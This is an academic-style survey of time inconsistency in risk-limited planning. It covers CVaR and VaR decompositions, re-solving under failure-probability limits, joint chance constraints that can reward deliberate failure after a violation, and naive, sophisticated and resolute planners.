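For CVaR, the approach rests on a formula for evaluating a fixed policy. If the next state is s with probability pₛ, then

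CVaR_α(X) = min over ζ of Σ ζₛ · CVaR_β(X | s), with β = αζₛ / pₛ.

The weights ζₛ add up to 1, and β can't exceed 1 in any state. An imaginary opponent shifts weight towards the states that are worst for the agent, and the agent then carries the level β into state s. In 2015, Chow and colleagues turned this formula into a planning method by choosing the best action for each pair of state and level.

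Hau and colleagues proved that this method can fail no matter how finely the risk levels are divided. They used the two-state example above, with α = 0.5. If the opponent puts weight ζ on the first state, the safe action is worth 10 − 10ζ and the gamble is worth the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50. An agent that commits to the safe action gets 0, because the opponent chooses ζ = 1, and one that commits to the gamble gets −14, at ζ = 0.4. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0. But the planning method in effect lets the agent choose its action after seeing ζ. The opponent's best choice is then ζ = 0.6, where both actions are worth 4, so the method returns a value of 4, which no policy can achieve.

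The error can also lead to the wrong action. In another example by Hau and colleagues, the method calculates a CVaR of 100 and selects an action whose true CVaR is 0, when another action would give 50. Increasing one of the rewards can make this loss arbitrarily large. Several published algorithms rely on the method, and one application is motion planning for automated vehicles. For entropic value-at-risk, a related measure based on exponential averages, Hau and colleagues found that a similar published formula can overstate the value even when the policy is fixed. Methods that keep track of the accumulated reward don't have these problems.

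Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain where the error comes from. They prove that, for a deterministic policy that chooses actions by state and risk level, the method's value is never below the policy's true CVaR. The two are equal only if one can assign every history a risk level that fits both the true worst cases and the policy's actions.

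No such assignment exists in the example where the method returns 100. The method carries a level of 0.5 into the first state, where its policy takes the second of three actions. With that action, the worst half of all cases consists entirely of runs through the first state, so the correct level there is 1. But at level 1, the policy would take the first action. This conflict can't arise for a policy that ignores the risk level, so the formula evaluates such policies correctly.

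Godbout and Durand also show that the state and the risk level may not be enough to choose an action. In the same example, if agents start with levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and each follows its own optimal policy, all three arrive in the first state with a level of 0.5. Yet the agent that started at 0.25 should take the second action, the one that started at 0.5 should take the third, and the one that started at 0.75 should take the first. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

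For value-at-risk, carrying a risk level does work. Hau and colleagues proved that, if α is the permitted probability of falling short,

VaR_α(X) = max over ζ of the minimum over s of VaR_β(X | s), again with β = αζₛ / pₛ.

Here the agent itself divides the permitted probability among the possible states, so no opponent acts against it. Choosing the division and choosing the actions are both maximisations, so their order makes no difference. The proof corrects an earlier version by Li and colleagues, who defined the quantile as the lowest qualifying value. Hau and colleagues use the highest, which matches the definition used in the news example. Under the lowest-value definition, the probabilities the agent assigns must add up to strictly less than α.

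In the news example, α is 0.2, which is also the probability of bad news. Bad news always leaves the agent short of 10, so the agent assigns the whole allowance to it and carries a level of 0 into the good branch. At that level it must choose the action with the highest guaranteed payment. A guarantees 10 and B guarantees 0, so it keeps A. The formula makes the quantile problem solvable by dynamic programming, but the objective remains time inconsistent, because an agent that reset the level to 0.2 after good news would switch to B.

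## Why a limit on failure probability changes along the way

An agent that maximises a quantile changes its plan when it learns something new and then applies the same probability again. An agent with a limit on its probability of failure can make the same mistake by reapplying that limit after it learns something new. It may then earn less and fail more often than under its original plan, or it may break the limit.

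### Storm and calm

Suppose an agent must keep its probability of failure at or below 0.1. The weather is stormy with probability 0.1 and calm otherwise. The agent learns the weather, then chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 0 and never fails. In a storm, the risky action gives a reward of 10 and fails with probability 0.5. In calm weather, it gives a reward of 1 and fails with probability 0.1. The agent keeps the reward even if it fails.

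| Action in a storm | Action in calm weather | Expected payment | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Risky | Safe | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Safe | Risky | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Risky | Risky | 1.9 | 0.14 |

Taking the risky action in all weather breaks the limit. Of the other three plans, the best is to take it only in a storm.

Now suppose the agent plans again once it knows the weather, with the limit still at 0.1. In a storm, the risky action fails half the time, so the agent rules it out. In calm weather, the risky action fails with probability exactly 0.1, so the agent takes it. Re-solving reverses both choices. The expected payment falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and in 1,000 runs the agent fails about 90 times instead of 50. If the risky action paid 100 in a storm, the original plan's expected payment would be 10, but re-solving would still give 0.9.

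The re-solving agent still stays within the original limit, because the overall probability of failure is a weighted average of the probabilities in the two kinds of weather and can't exceed 0.1 if neither of them does. Some other risk limits lack this property. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give an example with a limit on conditional value-at-risk, in which the only available policy breaks the limit at the start but meets it in every state that can follow.

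A lottery improves the original plan, because the best plan without one uses only half of the permitted risk. The risky action pays 20 per unit of failure probability in a storm (10/0.5) and 10 in calm weather (1/0.1), so the agent should take risks in a storm first. Always taking the risky action in a storm adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the probability of failure. This leaves 0.05 of the limit, which is enough to take the risky action in calm weather with probability 5/9. The expected payment is then 1.5, and the probability of failure is exactly 0.1.

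If the agent re-solves and can use lotteries, it takes the risky action with probability 0.2 in a storm and always in calm weather. Its expected payment is 1.1. Its failure probability is 0.1, the same as under the best plan, but it takes most of that risk where risk pays less.

### The risks in branches that did not happen

The right action in a storm also depends on how likely the storm was. Without lotteries, the best plan takes the risky action in a storm if storms have a probability of 0.1, but not if they have a probability of 0.05 or 0.3. At 0.3, the risky action would by itself add 0.15 to the overall probability of failure. At 0.05, storms are so rare that the agent earns more by using its allowance in calm weather. An agent that knows only that it is in a storm therefore can't tell whether to take the risky action.

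Branch probabilities don't matter in this way for an expected total, and Carpentier and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent knows when it plans. The original plan covers a distribution of possible states, but when the agent plans again, it has observed its state and plans for that state alone. They call keeping the same limit for this new problem a naive modelling choice. They also prove that the plan stays optimal if the agent's decisions can depend on both its state and the distribution over states that the plan implies. In general, however, this distribution is too large to compute with.

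A single number for each situation is enough to check whether a given plan is still optimal. Suppose the agent plans again at some step. Let F be the probability, as calculated at the start, that it has failed by then. Let P(h) be the probability of reaching situation h without failing, and r(h) the probability that the original plan fails from there on. The plan meets the limit δ if

F + Σ P(h) · r(h) ≤ δ.

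The numbers r(h) are the residual risk limits. In the storm example, F is zero, and the residual limit in a storm is 0.5 for both the plan with a lottery and the plan without one. In calm weather, the limit is 0 without a lottery and about 0.056 with one.

An optimal plan stays optimal in every situation h it can reach if the agent uses r(h) as its limit there. The argument is the same as for a fixed target. If another continuation from h had a higher expected reward and failed with probability at most r(h), switching to it at h would have improved the plan without breaking the original limit.

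Re-solving replaces every r(h) with δ. This leaves out the differences between branches, which causes the problem in the storm example. It also leaves out F, the risk the agent has already taken.

### Spending the same limit five times

Suppose a task has five stages, and the agent can either gamble or wait at each one. Every gamble fails with probability 0.1, and a failure ends the task. A gamble yields a reward of 5 at the first stage, 4 at the second, and so on down to 1, whether or not it fails. The limit on the probability of failure is again 0.1.

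The best plan is to gamble at the first stage, which uses up the whole limit, and then wait. The agent survives to reach the second stage with probability 0.9, and F is then 0.1, so the inequality becomes 0.1 + 0.9r ≤ 0.1. The residual limit r is therefore zero.

An agent that re-solves at the second stage with a fresh limit of 0.1 finds that it can afford one more gamble. The best time for it is now, since later gambles pay less. The same happens at every stage. Each of its five plans is to gamble once and then stop, and each keeps the probability of failure over the rest of the task at 0.1. Yet the probability that the agent fails at some point is

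1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

With 22 stages, the total probability of failure would exceed 0.9. To gamble at all five stages and keep the total at 0.1, the agent would need gambles that each fail with probability at most about 0.021.

This agent earns about 13.1 on average instead of the planned 5 because it takes more risk than the limit permits. The agent in the storm example stayed within the limit and earned less.

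The limit of 0.1 applies to the whole task, including gambles the agent has already survived. If 1,000 agents gamble at the first stage, about 100 fail, which is all the limit allows. If each of the 900 or so survivors starts again with a limit of 0.1, about 90 more will fail at the second stage, bringing the total to about 190. A gamble that an agent has survived can no longer hurt it, and its chance of failing at the next one is 10% whatever happened before, but applying the limit only to future risk allows more failures than the original limit did.

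### Haviv's example

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, uses a small example to argue that a limit on an expected value can violate Bellman's principle of optimality. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce the example and analyse it in detail.

The process starts in state x and ends up in one of three chains, which are groups of states that it never leaves once it enters. Each chain contains some bad states. With probability 0.5 the process goes from x to chain 1. Otherwise it goes to state y, where the agent makes its only choice. Action a leads to chain 2 and action b to chain 3.

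| Chain | How the process enters it | Reward per step | Share of steps in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance from x | $0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Action a at y | $10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Action b at y | $20 | 0.10 |

The agent maximises its average reward per step, and the expected share of steps in bad states must not exceed 0.125. From x, action a gives a share of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, which just meets the limit, while action b gives 0.15, which exceeds it. Any chance of taking b would push the share above 0.125, so the only permissible plan is to take a with certainty.

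If the process had started at y, the agent would have chosen b, because b's failure probability of 0.10 is below the limit and b yields twice as much as a. An agent that follows the plan from x and re-solves the problem at y will therefore switch from a to b.

Re-solving breaks the original limit in Haviv's example, unlike in the storm example, because the overall share rises to 0.15. The storm agent could meet the limit in either kind of weather, so the average met it too. In Haviv's example, chain 1 exceeds the limit whatever the agent does, so the agent has to compensate by staying well below the limit at y.

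### Frequencies and failure probabilities

Haviv's limit applies to an expected frequency, which can differ greatly from a probability of failure. A process that spends 5% of its steps in bad states will almost certainly visit one eventually. If a single visit counted as failure, all three chains would fail with probability 1.

A limit on failure probability nevertheless involves the same arithmetic as a limit on expected frequency, because both quantities are averages over branches, weighted by their probabilities. Carpentier and colleagues point out that a chance constraint is itself a limit on an expected value. Haviv's example becomes a problem about failure if we replace each chain with a single trial that fails with probability 0.20, 0.05 or 0.10. The limit of 0.125 then applies to the probability of failure, and the agent still plans a at x and switches to b at y.

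A failure probability includes every step of a process, whereas a long-run frequency gives no weight to any finite number of steps, so nothing that happens on the way from x to y counts towards it. An agent therefore can't use up any of a long-run limit in its first few steps, and the five-stage problem has no direct counterpart with long-run frequencies.

### The limit under which the plan stays optimal

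Chong and colleagues ask why a plan that is optimal at x must also be optimal at y for the same problem. Haviv had quoted Eric Denardo's version of Bellman's principle, whose wording doesn't require the limit to stay the same.

They prove that, under certain conditions, the original plan is optimal at any later state it can reach, provided that the limit changes. Suppose the original limit is d, the plan reaches y with probability p, and the expected share of bad steps is w if the process goes elsewhere. The limit at y is then

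d + (d − w) · (1 − p)/p.

The limit at y is looser than the original limit d if the failure probability on the other branches averages less than d, and stricter if it averages more. In Haviv's example, d is 0.125, w is 0.20 and p is 0.5, so the limit at y is 0.125 − 0.075 = 0.05, which only action a meets.

The plan sets aside the difference of 0.075 for chain 1, which an agent at y has avoided. Chong and colleagues describe it as the part of the constraint that the agent has spent in going from x to y, which is misleading because the agent hasn't visited any bad states that count. In the five-stage problem, by contrast, the agent has used up its limit by the second stage.

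In the proof, the agent maximises its reward minus a penalty for each step in a bad state. The same penalty must make the plan's choices optimal in every state the plan can reach. It can't be negative, and it must be zero if the plan doesn't use the whole limit. In the storm example with lotteries, a penalty of 10 per unit of failure probability makes the risky action worth 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 in a storm and 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0 in calm weather. The agent therefore takes it in a storm and is indifferent in calm weather, where the plan uses a lottery. The penalty is the same before and after the agent learns the weather.

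No suitable price exists in Haviv's example, although Chong and colleagues apply their theorem to it. According to the theorem, the reward from y equals the reward from x minus 0.075 times the price. The plan earns an average of $5 per step from x and $10 from y, so the price would have to be negative, about −67. The changed limit is still correct, because the replacement argument for r(h) also applies to frequencies. Any continuation from y with a higher reward and a share of at most 0.05 would also have improved the plan from x.

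When a plan doesn't use the whole limit, the formula of Chong and colleagues makes the unused part available in each branch, but the agent can use it only once. In the storm example without lotteries, the plan fails with probability only 0.05, and the formula gives a limit of 1 in a storm and 0.056 in calm weather. Each limit is correct if the agent follows the plan in the other kind of weather, but an agent that used both in full would fail with probability 0.15.

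### Squander or save

Chong and colleagues devised another example in which the changed limit looks unreasonable. A person wins a lottery with a small probability ε. A winner can either squander the money or save it. A person who doesn't win can buy a yacht or do without. Each choice leads to a chain with a fixed level of enjoyment per step and a fixed share of time spent broke. Chow and Pavone use the following values:

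| Outcome | Choice | Enjoyment | Share of time broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 1.00 |
| Win | Save | 30 | 0.05 |
| No win | Buy the yacht | 20 | 0.40 |
| No win | Do without | 10 | 0.20 |

The expected share of time broke must not exceed 0.3. When ε, the probability of a win, is small, this expected share depends almost entirely on what the person does if they don't win. Buying the yacht in that case would break the limit, so they don't buy it. This leaves 0.1 of the allowed 0.3 unused, and the plan can allot all of it to the unlikely case of a win. The limit after a win is then 0.2 + 0.1/ε, which is 10.2 if ε is 0.01. Since no share can exceed 1, this limit doesn't restrict the winner, who should squander everything.

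Chong and colleagues state that squandering is optimal if ε is below 1/11, but the exact bound is 1/8, because squandering after a win and doing without the yacht otherwise meets the limit if ε + 0.2(1 − ε) ≤ 0.3. At ε = 1/11, the limit after a win has risen by 1, from 0.3 to 1.3, which is more than squandering requires.

The gap matters in Chow and Pavone's version, where ε is 0.1. They conclude that saving after a win is optimal, with an expected enjoyment of 12. But squandering after a win gives an expected enjoyment of 14, and its expected share of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 is within the limit.

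The example also depends on a ban on randomised choices. Squandering adds 20 units of enjoyment and 0.95 units of time broke, or about 21 units of enjoyment per unit of time broke. The yacht adds 10 units of enjoyment and 0.2 units of time broke, a ratio of 50, so it is the better use of the spare allowance. If ε is 0.01 and the person can randomise, the best plan is to save after a win and otherwise buy the yacht with a probability of about 51%. Expected enjoyment is then 15.3, compared with 10.4 for the plan that squanders. With randomisation, squandering is not part of the best plan for any ε below 2/7.

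But randomisation doesn't remove the underlying problem. A failure probability of r in a branch with probability ε uses εr of the overall limit, so a rare branch can be very dangerous while adding little to the total risk. If the reward per unit of risk is also higher there, the best plan takes its risks in the rare branch even when lotteries are available. This happens in the storm example, where the agent fails half the time in a storm under an overall limit of 10%.

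### Is the form of the limit at fault?

Haviv attributes the problem to the kind of limit. Once the process has reached y, it can't enter chain 1, so the bad states there should not affect the choice between a and b. Chong and colleagues connect this objection to Alexander Shapiro's 2009 definition of time consistency, which requires that decisions not depend on scenarios that the agent already knows can't happen. Action a at y and the risky action in a storm both violate this requirement, because each is optimal only when we count what would have happened in another branch. Haviv preferred sample-path constraints, which must hold with probability one instead of on average. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* had already compared these with limits on expected cost.

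Chong and colleagues at first defend the changed limit, arguing that an agent can reasonably have less allowance at y if the plan needs some of it elsewhere, and that the plan still satisfies Denardo's wording. Later in the paper they concede much of Haviv's complaint and agree that the form of the constraint is problematic. Their example, squander or save, shows that the changed limit can also be far too loose. The winner can squander the money because winning was unlikely, not because a winner can afford to spend more.

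They propose that a constraint should apply only to what the agent's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, the limit would cover the share of bad steps in chains 2 and 3 but not in chain 1. The agent then plans from the start to take b at y and has no reason to change its mind when it gets there. However, the overall share of bad steps is now 0.15, which someone who cared about the original limit of 0.125 would not accept. The agent has no control over chain 1 at either x or y, and when it plans at x, it can keep the total down only through its choice at y.

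Some limits on a whole distribution seem hard to defend in any setting. Chow and Pavone give an example with a limit on the variance of total cost. The first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the second stage can cost 10 in either case. The total is then 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent chooses a second-stage cost of 20 when the first stage cost 0. This makes the total always 20 and the variance zero, but the agent has accepted an extra cost of 10 after good luck just to make the outcome more predictable. A limit on failure probability never gives an agent a reason to accept a higher cost in one branch merely to match another.

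The mathematics alone can't settle which later limit is right. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* gives a method for making a policy time consistent by choosing the later risk measures. The method works for any policy that no other policy uniformly improves on, so showing that some later criterion makes a plan consistent is a weak defence of the plan. The residual limit is better justified because it is calculated from the original limit and keeps the total failure probability within it.

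The purpose of the limit determines whether the total number of failures is the right measure. An operator with a large fleet of vehicles may care about failures across the whole fleet. The original storm plan is then better than the re-solved one, because it has a higher average payment and leads to 50 failures per 1,000 runs instead of 90. But a passenger who rides during a storm faces a 50% chance of failure, however rare storms are. If the operator promises every passenger a risk of at most 10% in any weather, the best plan without lotteries is to take the risky action only when it is calm. That plan is time consistent, but it leads to 40 more failures per 1,000 runs than the original storm plan.

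## What a risk-limited policy does once failure has happened

Many processes continue after a failure. A vehicle that strays into a restricted area still needs a route, and boats can keep fishing after the stock falls below a protected minimum. An optimal plan under a limit on failure probability also specifies what to do in these situations, but it does so without regard to safety.

### The probability of ever leaving the safe set

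A joint chance constraint limits the probability that a process leaves a set of safe states at any time during a task. For a task with N steps, states x₀, …, x_N and a safe set A, it requires

P(x₀, …, x_N all lie in A) ≥ α.

The permitted probability of failure is therefore δ = 1 − α. A weaker constraint limits the risk at each step separately, so the total risk can build up, as it did in the five-stage task. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues argue in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) that a guarantee on the whole path is usually more meaningful if the task has a fixed length. They show how to find the policy with the lowest expected cost that satisfies this guarantee.

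### One flag and one penalty

Whether a path has stayed safe depends on every state along it, so the current state isn't enough for dynamic programming. Schmid and colleagues add a binary flag b to the state. It starts at 1 if the first state is safe, changes to 0 the first time the process leaves the safe set A, and stays at 0 even if the process returns. The flag's expected final value is the probability that the whole path was safe. The flag only doubles the number of states, whereas a running total can increase it many times more.

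The next step replaces the constraint with a penalty λ for failure. For a fixed λ, the agent minimises

E[total cost] + λ · P(failure).

If ℓₜ is the cost at step t, the recursion on the augmented states is

J_N(x, b) = ℓ_N(x) + λ(1 − b),

Jₜ(x, b) = minₐ { ℓₜ(x, a) + E[ Jₜ₊₁(x′, b′) ] }.

The penalty λ applies once if the agent ever leaves the safe set, however long it stays outside. The penalty of 10 per unit of failure probability in the storm example worked the same way.

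To find the right λ, Schmid and colleagues use bisection. A higher λ never makes the optimal policy less safe, and never makes it cheaper. They start with a range that runs from 0 to

(cost of the safest policy − lowest possible cost) / (highest possible safety − α).

A bisection search solves the recursion for the midpoint of the range, checks whether the resulting policy is safe enough, and keeps the lower half if it is and the upper half if it isn't. Each round halves the bound on how far the final policy's cost can exceed the optimum.

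Often no single deterministic policy has exactly the required safety. The agent then draws one of two policies by lottery at the start and follows it throughout. Two policies are always enough because, if we plot each policy's cost against its safety, a lottery between two policies gives a point on the line between them, and the best achievable combinations all lie on such lines or at their ends.

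*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a vehicle must reach a target area within 15 steps with probability 0.6. One policy has a cost of 10.45 and succeeds 51.72% of the time, while another has a cost of 13.57 and succeeds 64.04% of the time. Choosing the second with probability 0.67, and the first otherwise, gives a success rate of exactly 60% and an average cost of 12.55. These figures are for a coarse grid of positions. In simulations of the vehicle's continuous motion, the same random choice between policies succeeded only 55.81% of the time, below the required 60%.

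### No reason to return to safety

Once the flag is 0, the agent incurs the penalty λ whatever it does next, so the penalty no longer affects its choices and it minimises expected cost alone. The policy after a failure is therefore the same for every λ, and Schmid and colleagues save computing time by calculating it only once.

Suppose a vehicle has just entered a restricted field. Turning back would cost 5 and involve one more unsafe step, while driving across would cost 3 and involve four more. Under the optimal policy, the vehicle drives across, even if λ is a million. It returns to the safe set only if that option has the lowest cost.

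The policy is therefore history-dependent even for an agent that has returned to safety. Two vehicles in the same safe place at the same time may behave differently because one of them crossed a corner of the field ten steps ago and no longer avoids it. If that vehicle re-solved the problem from its safe position with the original limit, its flag would go back to 1 and it would become cautious again. Re-solving before any failure, by contrast, can cause an agent to exceed its limit.

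The penalty also determines when an agent that is still safe will choose to fail. Suppose one course of action keeps it safe with probability v, and another has a lower cost but is certain to fail. The agent chooses the second if it reduces the cost by more than λv. With λ = 100, the reduction has to exceed 90 if v is 0.9, but only 20 if v is 0.2. Bad luck that lowers v therefore makes deliberate failure more attractive. Schmid and colleagues compare this with reinforcement learning, where a badly trained agent may break a rule for a short-term reward. More training can correct that behavior, but under a joint chance constraint, an agent following the optimal policy may still break the rule on purpose.

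### Charging for every unsafe step

An older method charges the agent for each step that it spends outside the safe set. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, developed it for tasks such as landing on Mars. They rely on Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

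P(any step is unsafe) ≤ expected number of unsafe steps.

If the right-hand side is at most δ, so is the left. Ono and colleagues therefore limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which is a sum over steps and needs no flag. With this limit, λ becomes a penalty for each unsafe step. For the vehicle in the field, the total to minimize is now 5 + λ for turning back and 3 + 4λ for driving across, so it turns back if λ is above 2/3.

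But a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is a different constraint, closer to Haviv's limit on the share of steps in bad states. The difference is small if failures are rare and brief. In a path-planning test with a 10% limit, Ono and colleagues calculated 0.087 expected unsafe steps, and the vehicle failed in 8.05% of 10,000 simulated runs. Lasting failures make the difference large. A failure that leaves the process unsafe for 50 steps counts 50 times, so under a limit of 0.25 expected unsafe steps, its probability can be at most 0.5%.

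The per-step charge can also favour the less safe of two policies. Schmid and colleagues give an example with three steps and two policies of equal cost. The first policy becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1 and then stays unsafe. The second is unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2. With a charge of λ per unsafe step, the expected charges are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so the agent prefers the second policy however high λ is.

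*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most earlier work doesn't solve the joint chance constraint directly but uses substitutes, such as the bound used by Ono and colleagues. Two agents with the same stated limit on failure may therefore behave in opposite ways after a failure, depending on how their designers implemented the limit.

### A vehicle and a fishery

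Schmid and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty in simulations. They adjusted λ separately for each so that both policies had the same actual probability of staying safe.

In the first test, a vehicle moves at constant speed for 20 steps while random disturbances push it off course. Its cost at each step is its squared distance from a central point, and it must avoid a restricted area with probability 0.9. Over 150 simulated runs, the policy with the one-time penalty and the policy with the per-step penalty both avoided the area 90% of the time, with average costs of 7,260 and 7,580 respectively. If the vehicle entered the area, the per-step policy left as fast as possible, while the one-time policy carried on through it. About 15 of the 150 runs failed, so if the policies differed only after a failure, the average difference of 320 would amount to about 3,200 per failed run.

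The gap is wider when the lowest-cost places are unsafe. In a second test, Schmid and colleagues put the restricted area in the middle of the map, where costs are lowest. With a required safety of only 0.1, the one-time penalty gave a cost of 1,522 and the per-step penalty 3,330. The full method of Ono and colleagues, which also uses Boole's inequality to check whether a policy is safe enough, gave 4,113.

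The fishery test lasts 100 steps. The aim is to catch as much fish as possible while keeping the stock at 13 units or more throughout, with probability 0.75. Below that level the population almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. The full method of Ono and colleagues finds no acceptable policy because it counts every unsafe step, and after a collapse nearly all the remaining steps are unsafe. Schmid and colleagues therefore again adjusted the per-step penalty using the true probability of staying safe throughout.

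| Penalty | Average catch | Timing of heavy fishing | Behaviour that leads to or follows a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the first violation | 130.13 | Earlier | Once the risk of collapse is high, tries to catch whatever remains |
| At every unsafe step | 121.69 | Later | Protects the stock until near the end, then collapses it on purpose |

The per-step penalty totals about 50λ for a collapse halfway through, but only λ for one at the last step. It therefore gives the agent a reason to delay a deliberate collapse, but near the end it may be too small to prevent one. Both policies preserve the stock 75% of the time, so this figure alone doesn't distinguish them.

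### Why Schmid and colleagues call these policies controversial

Schmid and colleagues warn that optimal policies under a joint chance constraint may be "controversial" in many applications. The constraint and the cost are both averages over endless runs from the same starting state, so the agent can reduce its average cost by deliberately failing in some runs. They consider the formulation suitable if the system returns to its initial state after N steps, the task repeats indefinitely, and the constraint no longer matters once the agent has violated it. They don't regard the per-step penalty as a general solution, because it doesn't solve the stated problem and its policies may not be sensible.

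Their own fishery example meets these conditions only in part. A collapsed stock leaves little to protect, but nobody can restore the fish and start again. With a single fishery, a 75% chance of preservation means a 25% chance of permanent loss, and a higher average catch over hypothetical repetitions does little for the people who depend on the fishery.

The choice of penalty hardly matters for a spacecraft landing. If the only possible failure is touching down on dangerous ground, the agent can fail at only one step, so the two penalties are the same.

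### Later work on deliberate failure

The 2024 paper replaces bisection with two linear programs, which give an exact solution when there are finitely many states and actions. It also extends the flag to tasks in which the agent must reach a target without first entering an unsafe area. The flag is 0 after a failure, 1 while the agent is safe but hasn't reached the target, and 2 once it has. The flag then stays at 2, so entering an unsafe area after arrival doesn't count as a failure. Success therefore also removes the agent's reason to stay safe. Schmid and colleagues call this behaviour "hedonistic" and suggest that other definitions of safety might prevent it.

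*A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2024) applies an augmented state to the same kind of task in reinforcement learning. The agent learns from recorded paths without a model of the system, and the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent satisfies the constraint with high probability while learning. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists that paper among four that have reported policies exploiting unsafe paths that do well on the control objective.

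The 2026 paper distinguishes reversible violations from catastrophic ones. A building that warms to 26 °C instead of 23 °C can cool again, so it may be reasonable to accept some discomfort to save energy. When an aircraft crashes, the standard objective counts the fuel it no longer burns as a saving, although the airline gains nothing from it. Schmid and colleagues therefore minimise only the cost of successful runs.

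The test used a simulated robot that has 15 steps to get past obstacles and reach a target. The robot must succeed with a probability of at least 0.6 while moving as little as possible. Each policy ran 1,000 times in each of four layouts.

| Layout | Successful runs, standard objective | Successful runs, new objective | Failed runs, standard objective | Failed runs, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
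| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 |

Failure here includes not arriving in time. Under the standard objective, the robot stayed near the start in most failed runs and took a longer, safer route in successful ones. Raising the required success probability only made the robot set out more often. Under the new objective, failures came from risky shortcuts, such as the slit, that reduced the energy used in successful runs. The deliberate failure in this test was therefore giving up on a delivery to save energy, which is much milder than a crash.

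If the new objective only set the cost of failed runs to zero, an agent on a safe but high-cost path could erase its costs by failing on purpose. To prevent this, the objective can also leave out high-cost successful runs, provided that the runs it counts still reach the required probability.

This removes the reward for deliberate failure but doesn't always rule it out. In a one-step example from the paper, one action has zero cost and always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The required success probability is 0.25. Under the standard objective, the optimal policy is to toss a fair coin between the two actions. Under the new objective, the coin toss is still optimal, but always taking the second action is equally good and succeeds twice as often. Schmid and colleagues propose a second calculation to select the safest of the tied policies. But as they define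 it, this calculation maximises only the successes counted in the objective. Those come to 25% for both policies, so it can't break the tie. They found no noticeable ties in their longer simulations.

The new objective gives the agent no reason to recover from a failure either. Once a run has failed, nothing the agent does next affects the cost or the constraint, so every continuation is equally good, including high-cost ones that the standard policy would avoid. This matters for a vehicle that could still drive out of a restricted area, though not for a crashed aircraft.

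## Whether an agent that re-plans follows its earlier plan

We can predict an agent's behaviour from its optimal plan only if the agent follows that plan. If the agent re-solves the problem later and gets a different plan, its behaviour depends on whether it switches to the new plan and whether it had anticipated the change.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

A naive agent re-solves its problem at every step and acts on the new plan, assuming each time that it will follow the rest of that plan. A sophisticated agent also re-solves at every step, but it predicts its later choices and takes them into account when choosing its current action. A resolute agent follows its first plan even when re-solving would give a different one.

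Strotz described both the person who keeps revising plans without noticing the pattern and the person who looks for the best plan among those they will actually follow. Robert Pollak developed this distinction between naive and sophisticated planners in 1968, and Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

In the storm-and-calm example, the agent learns the weather and then chooses between a safe and a risky action, with a limit of 0.1 on its probability of failure. Without lotteries, the three agents do the following:

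| Agent | In a storm | In calm weather | Expected payment | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Safe | Risky | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Sophisticated | Safe | Risky | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Resolute | Risky | Safe | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Foresight doesn't help the sophisticated agent here, because it has nothing to decide before it learns the weather. Suppose that, before the weather is known, someone offers each agent a guaranteed payment of 0.95 to skip the task. The naive agent declines because it expects to earn 1.0, but it earns 0.9 on average. The sophisticated agent accepts. The resolute agent declines and earns 1.0 on average.

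The sophisticated agent would also give up as much as 0.1 at the start for a device that forces it to follow the original plan. The naive agent sees no need for such a device, and the resolute agent follows the plan without one. If the agents can use lotteries, the best plan earns 1.5 and re-solving earns 1.1, so the device is worth up to 0.4. If the risky action yields 100 in a storm, the device is worth 9.1 even without lotteries.

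The device has to be irrevocable. Once a storm arrives, the original plan has a 50% chance of failure, which breaks the limit at any level of reward, so the agent would give up reward to be free of the device. Strotz expected such regret, since a commitment is only useful if the person would later want to escape it. As an example of a costly commitment, he said that he took his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought that people don't commit themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will also give something up to keep their options open. An agent that binds itself to a plan likewise loses the chance to correct errors in the model behind the plan.

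### Equilibrium policies

How does a sophisticated agent find a plan that it will follow? Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, treat the problem as a game with one player for each point in time. Player t chooses only the action at time t but cares about everything that follows. A policy û is an equilibrium if no player gains by deviating alone:

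J(t, x, û) ≥ J(t, x, u at time t, then û), for every action u,

where J is the value of a policy from state x, as player t judges it. With a finite number of steps, the agent can find such a policy by working backwards. It first finds what the last player will do, then what the second-to-last player will do given that, and so on.

In continuous time this definition fails, because an action that lasts only an instant has no effect. Björk and colleagues therefore let the player deviate for a short period h, divide the loss from deviating by h, and require that the result not be negative as h shrinks to zero. They note that there may be several equilibria, so foresight alone may not determine what the agent does. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) continues this approach and defines a new game for each combination of player and past trajectory.

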